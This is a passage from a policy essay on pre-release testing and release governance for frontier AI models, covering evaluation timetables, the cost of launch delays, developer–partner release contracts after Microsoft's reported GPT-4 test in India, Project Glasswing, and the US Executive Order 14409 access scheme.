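That plan leaves no time to act on what the government finds, because the partners get the model as soon as the government's 30 days end. It also leaves out the independent evaluators. If they need 20 business days, or four weeks, they can work at the same time as the government. Suppose that fixes then take 10 days and retesting takes another 7. The timetable becomes:

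| Dates in 2027 | Days before launch | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 4–31 March | 89–62 | The developer finds evaluators and agrees terms |
| 1–30 April | 61–32 | The government and evaluators test the first snapshot |
| 1–10 May | 31–22 | The developer fixes what they found |
| 11–17 May | 21–15 | Testers check the changed snapshot and the oversight body reads the results |
| 18–31 May | 14–1 | Trusted partners use the model |
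| 1 June | 0 | General release |

The first snapshot now has to be ready 61 days before launch. If the government wants its full 30 days with the repaired version, the evaluators must go first, and the total rises to 82 days (28 for the evaluators, 10 for fixes, 30 for the government and 14 for the partners). The evaluators can then retest during the government's 30 days.

The four weeks in March are for finding evaluators. Under the Code, a signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but only if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that starts looking in April won't have time left for testing.

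Retesting should cover more than the flaw the developer fixed. A change that stops one attack may reopen an old weakness, so OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra. Testers should also repeat a sample of the tests the first snapshot passed. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer describe the released version. The developer can limit this by making only safety fixes after 1 April. If it has to make other changes, it should give the testers a list so they can decide what to repeat.

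The people who read the results need time as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. Before GPT-4o's release, the testing team had to warn the advisory group that it would have little time to study the results.

OpenAI prepared for GPT-4o in two ways that other developers could copy. The team held practice runs so that human evaluators in several cities could start as soon as the model was ready. It also agreed with company leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Such a fallback makes alarming results much easier to accept, because the developer can keep its launch date. A developer without a fallback should not announce a date until the retest is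 over.

### What a delay is worth

An illustrative calculation shows why testers get so little time. None of the figures describe a real model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a serious flaw that the developer has missed, and a 60% chance that outside advisers would find it in time for the developer to fix it. If the flaw would cost the developer $5 billion, the advice is worth:

0.02 × 0.60 × $5 billion = $60 million

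If each day of delay costs the developer $20 million, the advice is worth a delay of 3 days.

Now suppose the flaw would do $50 billion of harm in total, including the developer's $5 billion. The advice is then worth $600 million, enough to cover 30 days of delay. The developer pays for the whole delay but would suffer only a tenth of the harm, so any delay between 3 and 30 days would benefit people as a whole but lose the developer money.

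The 30-day estimate could be too high or too low. Delay also hurts people who would have used the model, and if it costs them another $20 million a day, the estimate falls to 15 days. But some of the developer's lost revenue would go to a competitor, which is not a loss to society.

The calculation also assumes that the developer would lose money only from the flaw itself. A developer that fears its home government would withdraw a dangerous model could lose more. If that raised its possible loss to $15 billion, the advice would be worth waiting 9 days for.

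The cost of consultation depends on how much it delays the launch, not on how long the testing lasts. If a four-week evaluation delayed the launch by the full four weeks, it would cost the developer $560 million, far more than the $60 million it would gain. If the evaluators worked while the developer was still finishing its own tests, and the launch slipped by only 2 days, the cost would be $40 million, less than the gain. Starting early is therefore the cheapest way to give testers more time, provided the early snapshot is close enough to the final model.

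Testing earlier, alongside other work, may also be better for the public than a long wait at the end. Suppose testers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw in the first week and need three more weeks to reach 60%. Suppose also that each 30% is worth $300 million to everyone, and each week of delay costs $140 million. Delaying the launch for the first week is then worthwhile, but delaying it for the next three is not, because that would cost $420 million. The same three weeks could cost very little if they ran earlier, alongside other work.

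A developer under commercial pressure may still refuse to start early, because preparing a snapshot takes engineers away from finishing the product. Evaluators have little power to insist. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

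## Agreeing release rules with a deployment partner

Independent evaluators have little bargaining power over a developer, but a large deployment partner may have a great deal. The partner may supply the computers that train the model, own part of the developer and hold a licence to the model, as Microsoft has with OpenAI. In 2021 the two companies also set up a joint process for reviewing models before release. Microsoft later reportedly launched a model on its own, in the best-documented case of a partner doing so.

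### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the process in a statement for that year's UK AI Safety Summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one triggered a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board. The review was meant to happen before the model's first release or "downstream deployment", such as Microsoft adding the model to its Bing search engine.

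Staff from both companies documented for each review how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Where appropriate, they drew on simulated attacks and third-party evaluations. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product, which can have protections that the model alone lacks. In Bing Chat, for example, Microsoft added content filters and limited the number of exchanges in a session, because long conversations tended to drift.

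According to Microsoft, the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Its design was sensible because a capability threshold can catch a dangerous model whatever the companies call it, and written evidence lets each company check the other's work. But in its description, Microsoft didn't explain how the board settled disagreements or what would happen to a company that launched a model without the board's approval.

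### The test in India

An April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Microsoft did so without the joint board's clearance and, reportedly, against OpenAI's advice.

Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of "the breach" in India by chance. An employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about it, according to a magazine passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, a newsletter post by thezvi. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

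Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In 2023, Microsoft had been vaguer, telling Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That could be true even if the tests switched to GPT-4 in 2022.

Some details are still unclear. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. The quoted passage supports the narrower claim that Altman did not tell the directors, and it calls the system "an early version of ChatGPT" rather than GPT-4. The best-supported account is that Microsoft exposed Indian users to GPT-4, as it now accepts, and that the joint board had not cleared the test, according to journalists.

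### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

OpenAI's directors may also have been misinformed about what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

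Hagey relied on insiders, and Toner was one of the directors who voted to fire Altman in 2023. Fortune (2024) quotes her making the broader accusation that Altman withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. Her account is detailed and firsthand, but she is defending her own decision.

A similar allegation came up in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert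 witness criticised that conduct, but only on the assumption that the lawyer could prove it.

The jury rejected Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its original nonprofit structure (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict therefore doesn't show whether Murati's account was right.

### Why the contract matters

If the reports about India are right, the usual roles in a consultation were reversed there, with OpenAI advising and Microsoft deciding. Much the same happened with the wider launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. According to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI warned Microsoft to integrate GPT-4 slowly because reducing inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft went ahead. The chatbot,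 code-named Sydney, soon became notorious for its disturbing conversations.

A developer whose partner already has a working copy of the model can't prevent a launch just by deciding against it. The developer also needs a contract that forbids the launch, a way to find out if the partner launches anyway, and a penalty large enough to deter the partner.

The contract can also limit the developer. OpenAI's charter promised that if another company came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving this clause his top safety demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment. According to Tech Brew, he found as the deal was closing that it let Microsoft block any such merger. The New Yorker reports that Sam Altman denied the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud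 and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this. Whoever is responsible for safety at a developer should read the final draft of a partnership contract before anyone signs it.

### The clauses

The wording in this table is illustrative. It assumes that the partner can run the model itself.

| Clause | Weak version | Stronger version |
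|---|---|---|
| Who may launch | The companies will coordinate | The partner needs written approval from a named officer of the developer |
| What counts as a launch | General availability | Any use by people outside the two companies, including small tests |
| Countries | Worldwide | Listed countries only |
| Snapshot | The model and its successors | One identified version, with its safeguards |
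| Notice | Reasonable notice | 30 days, and silence means no |
| Suspension | The companies will discuss serious concerns | The partner stops the service within four hours of a request |
| Remedies | Damages after a lawsuit | A fixed payment and loss of early access to the next model |

The release rules should define a launch by who can use the model, whatever the partner calls it. Otherwise, a partner could give real users an unapproved model and call the launch an experiment. If Bing tested such a chatbot on 1% of 10 million users, 100,000 people would be using it.

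The developer should be careful about which releases the partner gets to approve, because requiring both companies' consent for every release gives the partner a veto. Instead, the agreement can require the developer's consent for the partner's launches without requiring the partner's consent for the developer's, and leave the partner free to decline a model it doesn't want to offer. The partner can still object to the developer's launch, and the developer can promise to answer, but the partner can't block the launch.

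Safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, and a developer may have nobody who can read complaints in those languages. A partner may also find it convenient to test in countries where problems attract little attention at home. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* describes a thread on Microsoft's own forum that began on 23 November 2022 with a complaint that the chatbot, Sydney, was "misbehaving". In another post, Sydney appeared to insist that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Al-Sibai could not verify the transcripts, but if they were genuine, Microsoft had more than two months' warning before the Western launch. The contract should require a partner to pass complaints about the model's behaviour to the developer within a few days, including those from tests the partner considers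 minor.

A model's name is not precise enough to identify a specific snapshot, so the contract could instead use a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the companies logged a hash for each test, they could find out within minutes whether Indian users had been talking to GPT-4 or to "earlier models". Approval should also cover the product's instructions and filters, and any further training by the partner, since each can change the model's behaviour.

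A partner needs time to prepare a product, but the developer may not have a final snapshot until shortly before launch. The contract can therefore divide notice into two steps. For a launch on 1 June, the partner would submit a plan by 2 May listing the launch countries, the number of users and the tools it will connect to the model. The developer would approve a specific snapshot later, after retesting. Having the plan early lets the developer object to a risky integration while engineers are still fixing the model.

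Notices should go to several people at the developer, including someone on its oversight body. In the OpenAI trial, Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Sending everyone the same document also helps when the chief executive is scrupulous, because a busy executive can forget to pass on news.

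A developer can suspend a model that it hosts, but it depends on the partner's engineers to suspend one that the partner hosts. One technical solution is to make the model require a digital key that expires each day unless the developer renews it. However, a fault in the renewal system could shut down a hospital's software, and a partner that controls the computers might be able to remove the key requirement.

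The contract should let the developer suspend the model in a single feature or country, and require the partner to keep an older approved snapshot ready as a replacement. The partner will worry about false alarms, but if the developer has to pay for every suspension that turns out to be unnecessary, it may hesitate in a real emergency. Capping the payment and waiving it for the first few days would share the cost without making the developer too reluctant to suspend.

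A financial penalty deters a partner from launching early only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds what the partner would gain. If an early launch would earn the partner an extra $40 million and there is a 50% chance that the developer would find out, the penalty must be larger than $80 million. Courts in some countries refuse to enforce payments far above any plausible loss, so the developer may need another remedy as well. Withholding early access to the next model is a credible threat if rival partners would get it on time. Threatening to end the whole partnership usually isn't credible, since the developer may need the partner's computers to keep operating.

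Even a severe penalty has no effect if the developer's leaders won't impose it. Hilton's description of the Indian test as "completely ignored" suggests that OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to confront Microsoft, whatever the contract allowed.

### Microsoft's current terms, and what several clouds change

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that Microsoft also keeps its 27% stake in OpenAI and will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

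These terms cover sales and ownership but don't settle who has to approve a launch or whether the joint safety board still has a role.

One term could affect release dates. OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the necessary capabilities. Read literally, the exception requires Microsoft to be both unable and unwilling. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases it as "unable or unwilling", which would make either enough. Suppose Microsoft could support a new model but wanted three more weeks for its own safety review. On the literal reading, OpenAI might have to keep the model off other clouds until the review ended, which would in effect give Microsoft a temporary veto. On Foley's reading, OpenAI could launch elsewhere immediately. The full contract may resolve this, but a developer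 negotiating a similar clause should state what happens when the partner is able to launch but wants to wait.

A developer loses less money by refusing a partner if it sells through more than one cloud. Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, 80% of it through one cloud. If that partner withdraws, the developer loses $16 million a day. If the partner accounts for only 40% of sales, and half its customers would move to another cloud, the loss falls to $4 million a day. According to Foley, OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before the April amendment, so its bargaining position was already changing in this way.

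The new terms do much less to reduce Microsoft's control over its own products. Its licence lasts until 2032, even if OpenAI also sells through Amazon. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to be careful, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose an early launch would earn Microsoft $100 million and reduce OpenAI's value by $200 million. Microsoft's 27% share of that loss would be $54 million, so it would still gain $46 million, although the two companies together would be $100 million worse off. Harm to Microsoft's own reputation could outweigh its gain, but a developer shouldn't count on that.

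Adding partners also creates more ways to lose control of a release. If each of three cloud providers independently has a 5% chance of launching something without approval in a given year, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. Each provider has a reason to hurry, since customers who want the newest model can get it from a competitor. A provider that finds a fault may be reluctant to report it if it expects to be the only one to delay its launch.

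A developer can reduce this pressure by setting the same earliest launch date for all partners and sharing each partner's safety findings with the others. Its confidentiality agreements would have to allow this sharing. A promise to let one partner ship first makes the pressure harder to reduce, because that partner has the most to lose from reporting a problem.

### Trusted partners and Project Glasswing

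Trusted partners usually get a model to protect themselves, so their agreement with the developer is different. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave nearly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. They included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike. On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more, which would bring the total to around 200, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The new invitees came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

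Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names Samsung, NATO and ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency) among the new members, though ENISA was reportedly still negotiating its terms. Governments can also influence who gets early access, as the US government did with GPT-5.6.

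The partners scan their own code for security flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to Anthropic's figures, the first group found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months (The Decoder, *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*), or about 200 per partner on average. This is good evidence that the model can find flaws in real software, which a laboratory test can only approximate, although the count comes from Anthropic, which built the model.

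To decide when to release the model, the developer needs to know how many flaws the partners have confirmed, how many they have fixed, and how many an older model would have found anyway. These figures are more useful for that decision than a total count of flaws. Suppose the partners have 10,000 confirmed flaws, fix 500 a week and find 300 more. The backlog shrinks by 200 a week and takes 50 weeks to clear. Anthropic expected competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so it could not safely assume it had 50 weeks. The developer and its partners would have to agree on which flaws to fix first, starting with those an attacker could exploit from outside the network.

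Partners can also report on the safeguards. A security team that uses the model every day will notice when a filter blocks legitimate work, and perhaps when it lets through a request it should have stopped. But the team has permission to attack its own systems and little reason to disguise its requests, so its experience is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold up against criminals. Anthropic said it would not make the model widely available until it had "highly robust safeguards", but it did not make the partners' agreement a condition.

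A deployment partner has a conflict of interest when it advises on the public release date. A partner with a large backlog of unrepaired flaws may need another two months, but it also benefits from its competitors not having the model during that time. Before accepting a request for more time, a developer should ask for records of confirmed and repaired flaws. It could also ask whether the partner would still want the delay if its main competitor received access tomorrow, since a partner that cares mainly about patching should say yes.

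Early access can give a partner a substantial advantage over competitors. The first group had about two months with Mythos before Anthropic invited the second. CrowdStrike could learn how the model finds flaws before security companies outside the programme had tried it, and use that knowledge in its own products. Cloud providers could make their services safer and tell customers so. Just knowing the model's capabilities early could help a company plan its prices or investments.

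Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It sells Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs using another of its models, Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder points out that Anthropic is in effect selling protection against attacks by models like Mythos, the same threat that Glasswing publicises. The partners' findings still suggest that the threat is serious, but a company choosing between possible customers may not choose the ones that most need help.

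In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji approved of the expansion but asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI should set the terms of such partnerships and decide whom to invite. A developer could answer part of this criticism by publishing its selection criteria and admitting direct competitors at the same time. It could also restrict partners' early access to defensive use and require them to report flaws in shared open-source code to its maintainers. These rules would be easier to enforce if the developer hosted the model and kept logs, since it could then check whether a partner was scanning code or building a product.

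Ji also warned that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them, especially for the companies that run critical infrastructure. Organisations with less money and fewer staff may benefit least. A large technology company might install an urgent fix overnight, while a small hospital may have to wait for a supplier and then for a time when it can safely turn off a machine. If a developer asks only its invited partners whether defenders are ready, it will hear mostly from organisations that can respond quickly. It could also ask small hospitals and water companies outside the programme how long they take to install a security update, without showing them the model.

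## Giving the home government access before release

A developer can't choose its home government the way it chooses its deployment partners. In 2024, developers in the United States began agreeing to let the Commerce Department centre now called CAISI test their models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites them to share their strongest models with a wider group of agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications.

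### What the order provides

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury and the Departments of War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a scheme for seeing models before release.

Clause (a) determines which models the government wants to see. The agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department helps design the scheme, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it about individual models, so the department's CAISI has no guaranteed say in which models count, even though testing models is its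 job.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead a significant choice. The NSA probably knows a great deal about how foreign hackers work. It also has an obvious use for a model that finds unknown security holes. A developer should remember this if the agency advises delaying such a model's public release.

The director both sets the standard and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider has the chance to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking, because they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

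For now, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out, a developer that disagrees with a designation can do little about it because the record is classified and the order defines no standard. If a developer's own tests suggest that its model is mediocre at hacking but the NSA designates it anyway, the agency may have used better tools, set a low threshold or made an error. The developer may never learn which, because the NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate".

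Under clause (b), a developer that takes part can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order doesn't specify who decides if the government and the developer disagree about a partner. Another section tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so officials may suggest smaller organisations than a developer would pick. That could help the defenders who are slowest to install fixes. But there are no public criteria for choosing partners, so a company that isn't chosen can't tell whether it failed a security check or lacked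 political connections. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to publish criteria.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and the order does not change agencies' powers under other laws, including the export controls that the government used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court against the government. If an agency leaked a model, the developer would have to rely on a separate contract or some other law.

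### When the 30 days start

The order gives the government access 30 days before developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same timing. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the step after government access as a narrow release to trusted partners, before any broad release. Summaries of the order often get this timing wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), for example, puts the government's access 30 days before public release.

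The order came too late to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, but the model's release dates show how much the difference can matter. The first Project Glasswing partners got the model in early April 2026, and Anthropic released a public version in the second week of June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Under the order, the government's 30 days would have started in early March. On the mistaken reading, they would have started around 10 May, when the partners had already been using the model for a month.

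Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers ten is still taking part. The order doesn't require the developer to wait for the agencies to finish or to respond to their findings. It also doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage and launches straight to the public. Such a developer would do best to count the access period back from the first day anyone outside the company and the government gets the model.

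### How 90 days became 30

In early May 2026 the White House was still considering a formal government review of new models. Some officials preferred that the government get first access to models but no power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

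Later that month the administration had a draft that was voluntary but allowed much longer access than the final order. In the version leaked to Gizmodo (*Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*), developers could give the government access up to 90 days before wider release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing a few hours before. Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Trump's adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous night, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Musk denied killing the order, according to the headline of The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

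Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government had started at 90 days, and the signed order allows 30. CSIS calls the result a likely compromise between officials worried about security and those more sympathetic to industry. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called it the industry's latest victory. Politico's description fits the numbers better, because the government gave up 60 of the 76 days between the two positions.

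The maximum is worth bargaining over even in a voluntary scheme, because officials tend to treat a published maximum as the normal amount. A developer could have offered 14 days under the 90-day draft too, but it would have looked less cooperative than offering 14 days under a 30-day maximum.

The number of days also affects how much testing the agencies can do. Thirty days include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that independent evaluators recommend for a full evaluation. That gives the agencies enough time if they start at once. Fourteen days include only 10 working days. With 90 days, the agencies could have tested a model, waited for the developer to fix it and tested it again.

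### What developers get from CAISSI

CAISI's agreements are older than the order and cover more than cyberattacks. The centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five as every major American frontier laboratory, though Meta is not among them. It lists the centre's main subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

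Developers often give the centre versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets the testers measure what the model can do without spending most of their time getting past refusals. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

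In return, a developer gets expertise that it can't easily hire. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the centre's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements the company's own tests (NewsGhana, *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*). The developer can then fix what the testers find. NIST calls such fixes "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no duty to make them and no deadline for the centre to report its findings.

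By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some of these may have taken place after launch, because the agreements also cover models already on the market and NIST doesn't give separate totals. It also doesn't report how often a test led a developer to change a model or its launch date, which would be better evidence that the tests matter.

### The August framework

The order asked the agencies to turn clause (b) into a detailed framework by 1 August. A White House official told CBS News that they met the deadline (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to it.

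The White House did not publish the framework. Observers had expected to read it because the order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who described them for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework:

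- covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either;
- excludes open models, whose parameters anyone can download;
- limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed logs;
- gives the review to officials from several parts of the administration.

Officials also reportedly asked companies for models as close as possible to the public version.

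Some of these points differ from the order. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order's test is about cyber capability. Axios doesn't specify whose employees the access limit covers. If it covers the developer's staff as well as the government's, it could interrupt the company's own work on the model for a month. Testing a near-final model makes the results more accurate, but it leaves the developer little time to act on them before its partners are due to get access.

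The exclusion of open models is the hardest to defend on safety grounds, since a developer can't recall them after release. A company could also avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters. Few companies would give away a valuable product for that reason alone, but one that was undecided about publishing might.

Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because if they were public, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers could see which abilities worry the NSA. It is less clear why the procedure has to be secret, since the White House could publish the rules on storage, timing and partners without revealing any test questions.

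Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the meeting. Officials encouraged them to bring near-final models, so they know roughly when to have one ready. A smaller developer with a fast-improving model may not know whether it qualifies or what taking part would involve. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned on the day of the meeting that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about joining. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. She adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders can't work out why a model passed or failed if the framework is hidden.

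CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and the White House appears not to have published it by early December. The White House has been more open about the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September, which deals with their internal controls and auditors. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for the accord, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those auditors work for the companies, so the accord doesn't replace the government's own tests.

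### CAISSI's money and independence

The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If it carried out its first 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, it did about 23 a year and could have spent at most about $440,000 on each, including salaries and computing. Its annual budget is half of what a single day's delay cost the developer in the earlier illustration. A developer that loses money whenever a review runs late therefore has a self-interested reason to want the centre better funded, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

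The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, and forced him out after four days. White House officials were worried about his links to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also been running the centre. Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it or change its role without a vote in Congress.

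In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarises. The same story describes a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials complaining that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing research. Customers and competing developers can therefore read only what a company chooses to say about its government tests.

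Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others argue that the staff might get more attention, and perhaps more money, if they were closer to the president.

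A developer could also suffer from political pressure in the other direction. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models when it renegotiated its testing agreement. If the centre then told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release, it would have to consider whether the advice came from the testers or from someone above them. If the warning rested on classified evidence, Anthropic would have to judge it partly by whether officials had treated other companies' models the same way.

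The developer can partly make up for the centre's lack of staff by supplying complete logs of each step an agent takes and software for searching them, so that a small team doesn't spend its first week building its own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers who check only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

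### Arguments about the voluntary design

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. A stronger argument for it is that developers are more open when a bad result can't automatically stop a launch. They already give CAISI models without safeguards. If CAISI could block a release, their lawyers would probably advise them to hand over only what the law required and to dispute every unfavourable test.

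Government capacity is another reason for caution about mandatory reviews. A team that reviewed one model at a time, for 30 days each, would need 20 months to review 20 models. Until the government has more testers, legally requiring developers to wait for a review could delay safe models as long as dangerous ones. A voluntary scheme lets officials spend their limited time on the models that worry them most.

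CSIS doubts that the order will change what developers do. The five largest participants were already sharing models with CAISI, and they can still offer less time than the government wants or launch despite a warning. Because the scheme is voluntary, it depends on companies that are willing to cooperate, and the riskiest release may come from one that is unwilling. The order does bring in agencies that know more about attackers, but a developer that ignored them would face no penalty under it.

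Other critics doubt that developers are free to refuse. Ropes & Gray warns that the review periods and partner lists could become requirements in practice. The order only describes the government and developers choosing partners together, but within weeks the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web (2026). An AI executive, speaking anonymously to Politico, compared the outcome to licensing, as Dean Ball did. The executive has an interest in lighter rules, but the OpenAI case supports the complaint.

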